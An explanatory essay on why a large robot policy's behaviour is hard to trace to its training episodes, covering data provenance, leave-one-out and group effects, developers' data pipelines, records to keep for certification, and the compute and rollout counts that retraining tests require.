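# Why a large robot policy's behaviour is hard to trace to its training episodes, and what that means for certification

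## What it means to trace a robot behaviour to its training data

A robot policy is a program that turns sensor readings, such as camera images and joint positions, and an instruction, such as "put the bin by the door", into movement commands. Engineers used to write these programs by hand, but increasingly they train them by fitting a large neural network to recordings of robots at work. Tracing a behaviour to its training data means finding the recordings that account for something a trained robot did. Machine-learning researchers call the causal part of this work training data attribution, which means estimating how much particular training data caused a particular output or behaviour. They developed most of its methods on classifiers and language models. Robots add a difficulty because they make hundreds of decisions in a row, and each decision changes what their cameras see next.

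### What a policy learns from

The basic unit of the data is an episode, one recorded attempt at a task, stored as a sequence of observations and actions. For example, *RoboQuest* (2026), a project on robots that search and inspect their surroundings, records twenty frames a second, each with three camera views, sixteen numbers for the robot's state and twelve for its action. Episodes of opening unfamiliar containers last 6.4 minutes on average, or about 7,700 frames. Text labels divide each episode into steps of roughly ten seconds, such as trying to pull a knob on the front of a box. A scripted expert produced these episodes. When a person performs the task or steers the robot through it, the episode is called a demonstration.

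*RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, uses a common file format from the open-source library that Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues present in *LeRobot* (2026). Along with each episode's frames, *RADAR* stores an identifying number, the instruction, the length and summary statistics of the signals. These fields are enough to find an episode again, but they don't record how it affected any policy.

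The usual way to get from episodes to a policy is behaviour cloning, which means training the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) is a case small enough to take in whole. Its data consist of 235 episodes, just under 40 minutes in all, in which an operator moved a surgical camera. The policy receives a pair of stereo images and an instruction, and puts out the next ten actions. At each recorded moment training compares the policy's proposal with what the operator did, and shifts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) so as to shrink the difference. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that make this average as small as possible:

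L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(s, a; θ)

Here s is a recorded situation, a is the action recorded in it, ℓ measures how far the policy is from producing a, and the sum runs over all N recorded moments in all episodes. The formula does not include success at the task. Agia, Sinha and colleagues point out in *CUPID* (2025) that developers train the policy to match demonstrations but judge it by whether it completes the task, so a demonstration that succeeded when it was recorded can still make the policy worse.

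Large policies learn from more than robot episodes. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, begins as a network pretrained on images and text from the web, which developers then train to output robot actions as well. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that wrote robot actions as text and learned from robot and web data together. Training usually has two phases. Pretraining uses a broad data mixture, which is a set of sources that each get a share of the training. Post-training then adapts the policy to one robot, one task or one standard of behaviour.

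Developers mix sources because episodes from the target robot are scarce. Other robots' episodes, simulation, video of people's hands and web images are easier to get in bulk, but less similar to the robot's job. Each robot body, or embodiment, has its own sensors and action format, so developers often attach a marker that identifies the robot an example came from. When developers compared versions of a VLA called π0.5 trained with and without particular sources, data from other robots and places mattered for work in homes the robot had never seen. Web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant, as Kadam and Parsa report. Such comparisons already trace behaviour to training data, at the coarsest level. They also show that a behaviour may come partly from data outside any episode, since web images are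 not episodes but can still affect what the robot does.

A source's share of training also need not be proportional to its size. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, was trained on datasets weighted by their size raised to the power 0.43. A dataset a hundred times larger than another therefore gets only about seven times the weight, so each episode in the smaller dataset counts about fourteen times as much as one in the larger.

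### Three questions inside the word "trace"

Suppose a household robot is told to put the bin by the door, and it drags the bin across the floor instead of lifting it. Someone then asks where that behaviour came from. The question could mean three things, and the answers might differ as follows (the numbers are invented).

An inventory of the training data establishes provenance, meaning what was in the data and where it came from. It finds 300 episodes with bins, 200 of dragging and 100 of lifting, which rules out the explanation that nobody ever showed the robot how to lift a bin. A search for episodes that look like the incident measures similarity. It returns a dozen, all of dragging, filmed in a similar kitchen with the same model of bin. Retraining tests causation, meaning what would change if the data had been different. The developers first retrain the policy without those twelve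 episodes, and it still drags the bin, because 188 others teach the same thing. They then retrain it without the episodes that turn out to matter most, a batch with no bins in which a different robot pushes chairs and crates, and it lifts the bin.

Agia and colleagues trained a real robot arm to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by picking it up and placing it. The demonstrations contained two slides for every pick-and-place, and the trained policy only ever slid. When the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which no camera could see, sliding failed every time. The inventory for this policy lists both methods. A search by resemblance would return the sliding demonstrations, which make up two thirds of the dataset, so it would help little. When the researchers chose demonstrations by their estimated effect on success and retrained,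 the new policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of trials. That is 21 or 22 successes in 25 trials per policy, which is a small sample but a large improvement. The original failure was caused by the proportions of the two methods in the dataset, together with a bin that differed from the ones in training. Tracing it to a single demonstration would therefore be wrong, and the training records contain nothing about the changed bin.

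Tracing by resemblance can also identify the wrong cause. In another of their experiments, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways if the book stood free and upwards if another lay on top of it. Both motions were equally common in the data, but each appeared more often against one background colour. In tests against a white background, the policy often pulled sideways with a book still on top, and it succeeded in only 44 percent of trials. The white background caused the failures, but an older method, which learns to tell the scenes of failed runs from those of successful ones, appeared to pick out the stacked book because it was present in every failure. Rebalancing the data to account for the background raised success to 84 percent.

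The same confusion arose earlier in research on language models. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which finds training sources that caused it. They observe that corroborative sources do not depend on the model, so the same sources would support the same answer from a different model. For robots, this means that a search comparing only recordings returns the same episodes for any two policies that drag a bin in the same way, even if they came to drag it for different reasons. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that a classical text search was better than influence methods at finding passages that state a fact, but those passages were often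 not the ones that most affected the model's prediction of it. The two sets of passages grew closer as models got larger, but this may not hold for robot policies, where "states the same fact" has no exact counterpart.

### The leave-one-out effect and the group effect

The causal question has an exact form. Write D for the full set of training data, θ(D) for the policy that training on D produces, and f for a number that measures the behaviour, such as the share of trials in which the robot drags the bin. The leave-one-out effect of an episode ξ is the change in f if developers retrained without that one episode:

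Δ(ξ) = f(θ(D without ξ)) − f(θ(D))

The group effect of a set of episodes S is the change if they retrained without the whole set:

Δ(S) = f(θ(D without S)) − f(θ(D))

If the robot drags in 90 percent of trials now and would drag in 60 percent without S, then Δ(S) is −30 percentage points. A negative number means that the data made the behaviour more likely.

Adding up the effects of removing single episodes can underestimate or overestimate the effect of removing them as a group. If two nearly identical episodes are each enough to teach dragging, removing one changes nothing because the other remains. Both leave-one-out effects are then zero, but removing both episodes might cut dragging from 90 percent to 10, a group effect of −80 points. If two episodes teach dragging only in combination, removing either one cuts it from 90 percent to 10. The single effects then add up to −160 points,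 although a rate cannot fall by more than 100. Redundancy is likely to be the more common problem in a large dataset, because developers record the same task many times. The leave-one-out effect of any one episode may then be close to zero even though the behaviour comes entirely from the data.

Many practical questions concern groups of training episodes. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, mention faults in a whole batch of data and the sharing of credit between data sources. For a robot, the group might be everything recorded by one operator or at one site. Groups are also difficult for influence functions, which estimate the effects of training data without retraining. In their standard form, they add up the separate effects of a group's members and so miss the interactions among them, a problem that *Interaction-Aware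 Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) takes as its starting point.

The definitions simplify by treating θ(D) as a single policy. Training usually involves randomness in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can produce policies that behave slightly differently. A measured effect can be attributed to the data only if it is larger than that difference.

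### Which behaviour, exactly?

Everything above depends on f, and "it dragged the bin" does not specify one. f has at least three candidates, and the choice between them can change which episodes the behaviour is traced to.

The narrowest behaviour to trace is a single action. When the gripper closed on the rim of the bin and pulled, f is the probability (usually its logarithm) that the policy assigned to that action in that situation. A broader behaviour is a rollout, one complete run of the trained policy, which Agia and colleagues score as +1 for success and −1 for failure. The broadest is a rate over many rollouts. With that scoring, the average over rollouts is 2p − 1, where p is the success rate, so the improvement on the bookshelf from 44 to 84 percent is a rise from −0.12 to 0.68.

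Agia and colleagues stress that attributing the actions in a rollout shows which demonstrations led the policy to take them, but not whether taking them was good or bad. To connect actions to outcomes, their method weights each action's attribution by how the rollout ended and averages over many rollouts. A single rollout is also hard to analyse because a retrained policy started from the same position sees different images as soon as it acts differently, so the old run has no exact counterpart to compare with. An investigator can only ask something like "would it also have dragged the bin from that starting position, and how often?"

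A trace also depends on which effect of the data is measured. Worledge and colleagues distinguish data whose removal changes a model's score on an output from data whose removal changes what the output means. For a robot, removing a set of episodes might lower the probability of dragging from 0.95 to 0.80, which is a real effect but still leaves the robot dragging most of the time.

### Why code is easier to follow

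In conventional robot software, an engineer can trace a movement back to the code that produced it. Separate modules handle perception, planning and control, and she can log each module's inputs and outputs. If an arm stops short of a shelf, she can find the planner's command, the line of code that computed it, the safety margin in that line and, in a well-documented project, the written requirement that set the margin. She can change the margin and know roughly what else will change.

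A learned policy has no such line. Each training step takes a batch of recorded moments from many episodes, computes how each weight should change to reduce the average error, and changes it slightly. This repeats many thousands of times. A final weight is the result of many small adjustments computed from unrelated episodes, and each adjustment depends on how the earlier ones changed the network. Inspecting the weight therefore does not reveal which episodes produced it. Some weights were not trained on the episodes at all. The endoscope policy processes its instructions with a pretrained language network that its developers left frozen, so whatever that network contributes comes from text that other people collected.

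Developers accepted this loss because the hand-built pipeline has weaknesses and learned policies improve with more data. Cadene and colleagues list three weaknesses: errors that compound from module to module, simplified models of physical contact, and the amount of expert labour each new setting requires.

The contrast is becoming slightly less sharp. π0.5 writes a short text subtask before it acts, which an investigator can read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Kadam and Parsa mention but don't review because Google has published no method details, control robot arms by writing and running code. An investigator can trace a movement to a line of that code, but a trained model wrote the line, so the investigator still has to find which training data led the model to write it.

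### Who asks, and in what order to answer

People want a trace for different reasons. An engineer fixing a fault wants a better next policy, and can work with rough estimates of each episode's influence as long as harmful episodes rank below helpful ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes tracing a deployed policy's successes and failures to influential demonstrations for this purpose, to help with diagnosis and data selection.

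An accident investigator studies a single past rollout and may have to say who is responsible for it. A good ranking on average is much weaker evidence for a single case. A certifier cares about future behaviour in all the situations a robot may meet, including untested ones, and laws and safety standards set some of what she must ask for. A customer who wants data removed first needs to know which episodes came from his building and which policies were trained on them. The group effect comes up only after that, and it may not settle the matter, because he may want his recordings gone even if removing them wouldn't change the robot's behaviour.

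All four have to begin with the training record, because engineers can't remove, search or weigh episodes they can't list. The next step is removing episodes and retraining, which measures the causal effect directly and sets the standard for methods that avoid retraining. Retraining a large policy for each suspect episode is too expensive, so engineers search for similar episodes to narrow down the suspects, then estimate influence without retraining, first on small policies and then on large ones with mixed data. They need to check these estimates before anyone relies on them. The final step is to decide what the law requires developers to be able to trace, and what a certifier or an investigator can conclude when part of the trace is missing.

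## Reconstructing what the policy was trained on

An inventory of training data lists everything that shaped a policy's weights, in enough detail that someone could find each recording again. For the endoscope policy, the inventory only has to cover one folder of 235 episodes. A large VLA's data come from several organisations, enter training in stages and pass through software that changes them. Whoever makes the inventory has to establish what data each stage used and whether those data include anything that counts as an episode.

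### From web images to the robot's own attempts

Most of a VLA's weights start out in a vision-language model, often one that somebody else trained. The largest version of the policy in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) has 10.5 billion weights, and about 8.8 billion of them belong to its backbone, Qwen3-VL, a general model of images and text. Most of Qwen3-VL's training data doesn't record attempts at robot tasks, so it has no episodes to trace behaviour to. An investigator can often say little about this data beyond the backbone's name and version. Xiaomi also mixed image-and-text data into the robot training, one sample for every nine manipulation samples, to preserve the backbone's general abilities.

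Some of this image-and-text data comes from robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which covers an earlier model, describes a set of more than 80 million samples. The developers made part of this set by turning robot recordings into captions, questions and planning exercises. In *RoboAlign*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write question-and-answer pairs from robot images and the robot's recorded actions. An episode can therefore enter training twice, and deleting it from the action data does not remove the questions written from it.

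The robot pretraining mixture consists of episodes in the ordinary sense. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection that many academic VLAs start from, pools more than a million of them from 22 robot bodies and 21 institutions, according to Kadam and Parsa. Most companies train mainly on their own recordings. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, combined open datasets with its own data from eight distinct robots, by its own count. Kadam and Parsa count seven configurations, and without a list of episodes an outsider can't tell whether the two counts cover the same data.

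Several of the largest collections contain few robots or none. People recorded Xiaomi's pretraining data with handheld grippers and head-level cameras in homes, shops, factories and offices. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, an announcement from November 2025, describes thousands of collection devices and robots. A news report on the company's next model, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, identifies the devices as pincers that people wear while they work. These recordings include a gripper's motion, so they can serve as episodes even though no robot took part.

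Ordinary video of people's hands has no recorded actions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Foundation to Application* how they estimated these actions for LingBot-VLA 2.0, a policy from the company Robbyant. Software estimates the movement of the wearer's camera and the pose of the hands in each frame, then combines them to get the hands' path through the room. The policy trains on that path as if someone had measured it, so an error in the estimate can teach a movement that nobody made. The developers reject paths with sudden jumps or impossible poses, but they accept clips in which only a fifth of the frames have a valid hand pose. Dyna Robotics goes further and pretrains its DYNA-2 model on video without action data. An investigator could find the relevant clip, but it would contain no command to compare with the robot's.

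Simulated episodes have complete records of states and actions, and developers can replay them exactly if they kept the simulator version, the scene and the random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices). *GR00T N1* (2025), on a humanoid policy from NVIDIA, describes a mixture of real, human and synthetic data. Kadam and Parsa put the synthetic part at 780,000 simulated episodes and 300,000 "neural trajectories" produced by a video-generating model. Developers can list a neural trajectory in an inventory, but the event it shows never took place, even in a simulator. It comes from the video model and that model's training data.

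Post-training data are usually the easiest to list, because there are fewer of them and the people who deploy the robot often collected them. One organisation may therefore hold the post-training episodes while another holds all the earlier training data. NVIDIA's example of adapting its GR00T 1.7 model to move an apple onto a plate uses 400 demonstrations from several sessions. Xiaomi's post-training set is much larger, at about 10,000 hours, including over 7,200 from the company's own robots, over 1,000 from handheld grippers, and public datasets such as the 2022 RT-1 recordings.

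Reinforcement learning adds data that the robot generates itself. The policy attempts a task, a score records how well the attempt went, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Suppose the household robot, in one of a thousand practice runs, happens to tip the bin over and roll it to the door. The run finishes quickly and scores well, so training makes rolling more likely. Later runs contain more rolling, and eventually the robot always rolls the bin, though no person demonstrated this. An investigator can point to the practice runs if the developers saved them. But an earlier version of the policy produced those runs, so the explanation also involves that version and the score, which rewarded speed and ignored spilled rubbish.

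π\*0.6, a successor of π0, learned from demonstrations, its own runs and experts' corrections together. Its training method fits a second network that predicts how well a run will go, then tells the policy how much better or worse than predicted each action turned out. Failed runs stay in the data with a poor rating. The same recording can therefore make a movement more likely or less likely, depending on a rating that another trained network helped to produce.

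Some reinforcement learning still uses recorded demonstrations. Kim and colleagues reward their model for reproducing recorded actions, which they write as a string of symbols. The accuracy part of the reward is the share of the string that the model gets right before its first mistake, so if the model gets the first six of eight symbols right and the seventh wrong, it scores 0.75. Each such reward is calculated from a recorded episode, which an inventory can list.

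### How much there is to list

The table gives the amounts of robot and human recordings that developers reported. The figures for RT-1, OpenVLA, π0 and π\*0.6 come from Kadam and Parsa. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the figure for the first LingBot-VLA, and Generalist AI's *GEN-1* reports the figure for the GEN-1 model. Robotics and Automation News (2026) covered GEN-1's release in April.

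| Policy | Date | Reported amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | December 2022 | about 130,000 episodes | 13 robots of one type |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 970,000 episodes | a selection from Open X-Embodiment |
| π0 | October 2024 | about 10,000 hours | the company's own robots, with open datasets in addition |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 hours | collection devices and robots |
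| π\*0.6 | November 2025 | "tens of thousands of hours" | demonstrations, the robot's own runs, corrections |
| LingBot-VLA | January 2026 | about 20,000 hours | nine types of two-armed robot |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | 500,000 hours | real-world recordings, many from wearable pincers |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | July 2026 | about 60,000 hours | 50,000 from robots, 10,000 of human video |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | over 100,000 hours | handheld grippers, before post-training |
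| DYNA-2 | August 2026 | over 1 million hours | human video |
| GR00T 1.7 | by October 2026 | about 40,000 hours | 32,000 of robot and human data, 8,000 simulated |

These are all developers' own counts, and the largest come from company announcements. Some are in hours and others in episodes, which can't be compared without knowing how long the episodes are. At 6.4 minutes per episode, the average for opening containers in *RoboQuest*, π0's 10,000 hours would make about 94,000 episodes, fewer than RT-1 had. At half a minute each, they would make 1.2 million. Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of papers describe training data in incompatible units or give no quantity. NVIDIA's 32,000 hours for GR00T 1.7 include both robot demonstrations and human video. Kadam and Parsa used the release notes to put the human video at 20,000 hours, which would leave about 12,000 for robots if both counts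 describe the same data.

These datasets are too large for anyone to inventory by watching the recordings. A person watching 2,000 hours a year would need fifty years to get through Xiaomi's pretraining set. Generalist AI has built an internal tool that takes a text description, finds the region of the dataset with similar labels and plays a random sample of videos from it. The company demonstrated the tool on less than 1 percent of the data. A random sample helps people get to know a dataset, but making an inventory requires finding and counting every match.

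### How an episode loses its identity

Developers process recordings heavily before training, so even a complete list of recordings would not describe the data the policy learned from. Suppose the household robot's 300 bin episodes, 200 of dragging and 100 of lifting, go through steps like those that developers report.

Some recorded episodes are filtered out before training. Wu and colleagues collected about 90,000 hours on robots for LingBot-VLA 2.0 and kept 50,000. Their software drops an episode if its motion is too jerky by the standard for that robot, or if the robot stays almost still for more than 95 percent of the time. Human annotators then compare the video with a drawing of the robot in its recorded joint positions, and remove episodes where the two don't match. A filter like this could itself cause the dragging. If the arm shook when lifting full bins, the smoothness rule might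 remove most of the lifts and few of the drags. The investigator would then find 100 lifts in the archive, although the policy had trained on only a dozen.

Next, a model rewrites the instructions. For LingBot-VLA 2.0, a vision-language model divides each recording into subtasks and labels each with one of 18 categories. One category, "move", covers the whole sequence of grasping, carrying and releasing an object to relocate it. Lifting a bin and dragging it by its rim could both be labelled "move the bin". Xiaomi's developers cut recordings into segments of equal length, regardless of what stage the task had reached, and had a model describe how the scene changed in each one. The model captioned all 100,000 hours in about two weeks. If the captions replace the operators' original instructions and nobody keeps the originals, an investigator can no longer tell a badly performed demonstration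 from a badly labelled one.

The actions change too. LingBot-VLA 2.0 stores the state and action of every robot in the same 55 slots, 14 of them for arm joints and 12 for finger joints, and pads the slots a robot doesn't use. Xiaomi's developers express each arm movement relative to the gripper's current pose and align the axes across devices, so "forward" has the same numerical value on any hardware. This helps robots learn from one another's data, but the arm movements alone may no longer show which robot they came from. The recorded action may also not be purely the operator's. NVIDIA warns that its humanoid's balance controller helps compute the joint targets that the policy later imitates, so a different controller yields different training data for the same motion.

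Developers then usually normalise the numbers by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread, both computed over a whole dataset. If they remove some episodes and recompute these statistics, the normalised numbers for the remaining episodes shift slightly, so developers running a retraining experiment have to specify whether they use the original statistics or recomputed ones.

The policy is trained on chunks, which are short runs of consecutive actions. Wu and colleagues used chunks of fifty actions for the first LingBot-VLA, which is under two seconds at thirty actions a second. A one-minute episode at that rate has 1,800 recorded moments and can yield 1,751 overlapping chunks, with most actions appearing in fifty of them. Some developers compress the chunks further. Kim and colleagues use a scheme called FAST, which describes the motion across a chunk as a sum of slow and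 fast waves, rounds their sizes and merges common combinations into single symbols. Each symbol then describes part of the whole chunk's motion and doesn't correspond to any single recorded moment.

Sampling decides how often the policy sees each chunk. In Xiaomi's post-training, the company's own robot data supply 85 percent of the samples and the public robot datasets 5 percent. The public datasets hold roughly 1,800 hours, by subtraction, so an hour of the company's data counts about four times as much as an hour of theirs. Random drawing also leaves gaps. If training draws T examples in all, a source supplies a share w of them, and that source holds N possible examples, then each one comes up on average

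λ = Tw / N

times, and the probability that it never comes up is about e^(−λ) when draws are independent. With λ = 1, training never uses 37 percent of the source's examples. A whole episode has so many chunks that some will almost certainly come up, but the two seconds in which a gripper slipped may not. The dataset would still list them.

Lastly, one demonstration can be turned into many. MimicGen, a data-generation system from 2023, cuts a person's demonstration into segments that each relate to one object, shifts them to fit new object positions, replays them in simulation and keeps the attempts that succeed. If a developer made 500 variants of a demonstration in which a person dragged a bin, the dataset would appear to contain 501 independent examples of dragging, but all of them would come from one person's choice. An investigator would therefore need to measure the group effect of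 all 501, which is possible only if each variant carries the identifier of the original demonstration.

### What developers disclose, and what an outsider can do with it

Developers' disclosures about training data range from a few sentences in an announcement to code that rebuilds the training set. NVIDIA publishes the weights of GR00T 1.7 under a licence that permits commercial use, and names the three simulated sources of its training data. An outsider can use the weights to run the policy in a re-creation of the incident and test whether changing the bin's colour or mass changes the policy's behaviour. She can also fine-tune the policy, or compute how an example of her own would change its weights. But she can't tell from the weights alone which episodes NVIDIA used. Kadam and Parsa note that the GR00T versions after N1 appeared without papers, so outsiders can't check the data and evaluations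 for those versions to the usual standard.

Some releases include the data from one training stage but not another. For the first LingBot-VLA, Wu and colleagues offer the code, the base model and the benchmark data, which include 39,000 demonstrations for post-training on 100 tasks. An outsider could search those demonstrations for the source of a behaviour. But if the behaviour came from the 20,000 hours of pretraining data, the search would find nothing, or it would return a plausible demonstration that had little to do with the behaviour.

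Naming public datasets helps more, but it doesn't identify the episodes used. *VLA-Δ* (2026) describes a pretraining set selected from three named collections and filtered for complete images, instructions and actions. One of them, RH20T, holds more than 110,000 sequences, and VLA-Δ takes 108 hours from it. If those hours included every sequence, the average length would be about 3.5 seconds, so the developers presumably used only part of the collection. An outsider can download RH20T and search it, but can't tell whether a match was in the training set without a manifest, a file listing the episodes used. The same uncertainty can arise within a single paper. Xiaomi's developers tested their policy in unfamiliar homes after post-training it on a varied subset of their own robot data, so the full dataset doesn't show what the policies behind those results were post-trained on.

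Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A1*, commit to releasing their policy's weights, training code, data-processing scripts and manifests, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and evaluation scripts. They pretrained the policy on six public datasets and 15,951 episodes of their own. With these materials and all the data, an outsider who could pay for the computing could rebuild the training set, follow an episode through each step and retrain the policy without it. Their description doesn't make clear whether the release includes their own episodes or only the scripts that process them. Those episodes may matter most to a trace, because the team collected them on the kinds of robot it planned to deploy.

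The open policy A1 performed about as well as π0 on RoboChallenge, a test on real robots. A1's developers report success rates of 29.00 percent for A1 and 28.33 percent for π0, a difference too small to rank the two. This suggests that a policy with a listable training set can match a well-known one from 2024, but it is little evidence about policies trained on a hundred thousand hours or more. Companies also have other reasons to withhold recordings, such as the privacy of the people whose homes appear in them. They could still keep complete internal records and open them to an investigator, whatever documentation the law requires.

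### Records to keep while training

The developer has to keep most of these records during training because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. They are much smaller than the recordings. At thirty frames a second, 100,000 hours contain 10.8 billion moments, and an eight-byte identifier for each would take 86 gigabytes per pass through the data. Generalist AI measures its compressed recordings in dozens of petabytes, several hundred thousand times as much. A checkpoint of a policy with 10.5 billion weights takes about 21 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or several times that with the extra values needed to resume training.

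Source labels are already useful in ordinary development. Generalist AI records which partner collected each batch and whether the collectors followed specific tasks or did as they liked. These labels let it train models on different batches and decide what to collect next. The records below would let an investigator ask more detailed questions.

| Record | Question it makes answerable later |
|---|---|
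| Name and version of the backbone, with any list of its training data | Could the behaviour have come from before any robot training? |
| Identifier for each episode, with date, site, operator, robot and controller version | Which policies trained on recordings from this building, or from this faulty controller? |
| Parent episode, generator version and settings for every synthetic episode, caption or question | What else has to go if this demonstration goes? |
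| Rejected episodes and the rule that rejected each | Did nobody record the safer method, or did a filter remove it? |
| Original and rewritten instructions, with the model that rewrote them | Did the person perform the task badly, or did the label describe it wrongly? |
| Processing code, cutting points and normalisation statistics | What numbers did the policy actually receive from this episode? |
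| Sampling weights for each stage | How much did this source count, and how should retraining share out its weight if it is removed? |
| Data order: the identifiers of the examples in every training step | Did the policy ever train on the two seconds in question, and when? |
| Random seeds and software versions | Can the developers repeat the original run closely enough to compare it with one that leaves data out? |
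| Checkpoints from every stage, with the optimiser's state | Did the behaviour appear in pretraining, in post-training or during reinforcement learning? |
| Practice runs from reinforcement learning, with their scores and the checkpoint that produced each | When did the robot first do this, and what rewarded it? |

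## Testing by removing episodes and retraining

With complete records, an engineer can measure how a set of episodes affects a policy by retraining without them. For the household robot that drags its bin, she removes the suspect episodes, repeats the rest of the training, runs the old and new policies from the same starting positions, and compares how often each one drags the bin. The difference is the group effect itself, so researchers judge faster methods by how closely they match the results of retraining. Measuring the effect of a single episode on a large policy this way is not feasible, and a bigger computing budget would solve only some of the problems.

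### What has to stay the same

An engineer who removes episodes and retrains the policy must decide how long to train. If she removes 1 percent of the data, she can keep the same number of passes through the dataset and train for 1 percent fewer steps, or keep the same number of steps, so that each remaining episode is used slightly more often. The two choices can give different answers, so she has to state which one she made.

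Developers also change the training in response to the data. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes adding DROID, a varied collection of robot episodes, to the training mixture at a weight of 10 percent. The policy's accuracy on DROID's actions stayed low, so the developers dropped the collection for the final third of training. If half of DROID had been missing from the start, they might have decided differently. A retraining test normally repeats their original decision, so it misses any effect the episodes had by influencing the developers' choices.

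An outsider also can't retrain OpenVLA from scratch, because it builds on three pretrained networks whose developers released the weights but not the training data. Retraining can therefore measure what the robot episodes added to those networks, but not how the earlier training data shaped the policy.

### One training run per episode

OpenVLA is useful for estimating the cost because its developers published both numbers the estimate needs. They trained it on 64 A100 processors for 14 days, about 21,500 GPU-hours, using 970,000 episodes. Measuring every leave-one-out effect would take one run per episode:

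21,500 × 970,000 ≈ 21 billion GPU-hours

The original 64 processors would need about 37,000 years, and a cluster of 100,000 would need 24.

The compute needed for a training run has fallen since 2024. *InstructVLA* (2025) reports that action pretraining took 27 hours on 64 A100s, about 1,700 GPU-hours. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) reports two days on eight of the newer H100s, or 384 GPU-hours. At 384 GPU-hours each, 970,000 runs would still take about 370 million GPU-hours.

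Retraining without individual episodes is more feasible for post-training. Fine-tuning the same human-video policy on real robot data took eight hours on eight H100s, or 64 GPU-hours. A developer with 400 post-training demonstrations, the number in NVIDIA's apple example, would need about 26,000 GPU-hours to retrain without each one in turn, if every run took 64. That is close to the compute used to train OpenVLA once. A company could do this, but it would then have to tell 400 nearly identical policies apart.

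### How many rollouts it takes to see a difference

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and the engineer runs it n times. Her measured success rate will vary by chance, with variance p(1−p)/n. When she compares two policies with n rollouts each, the variances add, so the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of √(2p(1−p)/n). At the usual 5 percent significance level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of exceeding that threshold, the true difference d must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

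d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1−p)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of rollouts needed for each policy:

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1−p) / d²

For a policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time, p(1−p) is 0.16. Detecting a 10-point change in success rate takes about 250 rollouts per policy, and detecting a 1-point change takes about 25,000, because a change one-tenth the size requires a hundred times as many rollouts. The formula assumes that the rollouts are independent and that both policies' success rates are near p.

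*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) reports that OpenVLA takes an average of 210 seconds per run in simulation, so 25,000 rollouts would take nearly 1,500 GPU-hours. On a real robot, at two minutes each, they would take more than a hundred eight-hour days, not counting the time to reset the scene. The engineer needs this many rollouts for each of the two policies.

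Even careful evaluations use far fewer rollouts. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations with policies trained on one task. The evaluators didn't know which policy they were running, the order was random, and an image laid over the camera view helped them put each object back in place. They ran 50 real rollouts and 200 simulated ones for each task, policy and test condition. *DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, uses 300 simulated rollouts per policy and task but only 15 real ones. If a policy fails all 15, the benchmark's 95 percent interval still includes true success rates as high as 20 percent.

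The table applies the formula to these numbers, again for a policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The result for the smallest sample is only a rough guide.

| Evaluation | Rollouts per policy | Smallest change with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| *DuoBench*, real robot | 15 | about 41 points |
| TRI LBM Team, real robot | 50 | about 22 points |
| TRI LBM Team, simulation | 200 | about 11 points |
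| *DuoBench*, simulation | 300 | about 9 points |
| TRI LBM Team, five simulated tasks pooled | 1,000 | about 5 points |

Mistakes in judging the rollouts also limit how small an effect the test can detect. When other staff rechecked about 27 percent of the Toyota team's real rollouts, they disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31 percent of cases. Mistakes that affect both policies equally partly cancel out, but an engineer looking for a 1-percentage-point effect would have to show that they do.

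Testing many episodes also produces false alarms. At the 5 percent level, testing 970,000 episodes that have no effect would flag about 48,500 of them. Dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests would prevent this, but would require about five times as many rollouts.

A graded score can detect differences between policies that a count of successes misses. In one of its simulated experiments, the Toyota team couldn't tell its policies apart by success rate because the rates were too low, but it could by the share of steps each policy completed. For the bin, the engineer could measure the fraction of the distance to the door that the bin travelled on the floor. This would also register a policy that lifts the bin and then drops it.

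### Small changes in action grow during a rollout

Removing an episode changes a policy's actions first and its success rate only through them. Suppose the removal makes the robot choose a noticeably different movement in 1 percent of its decisions. The Toyota team's policies predict 16 actions at a time, execute eight and then look again, at ten actions a second, so they make 75 decisions a minute. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one different movement in a minute is

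1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 53 percent

If the policy decided anew at every action, 600 times a minute, the chance of a different movement would be above 99 percent. After the first different movement, the two rollouts diverge, and the error can grow if the new scene is unlike anything in the demonstrations. Predicting actions in chunks reduces this growth, as Kadam and Parsa note, and has become standard in recent policies for handling objects.

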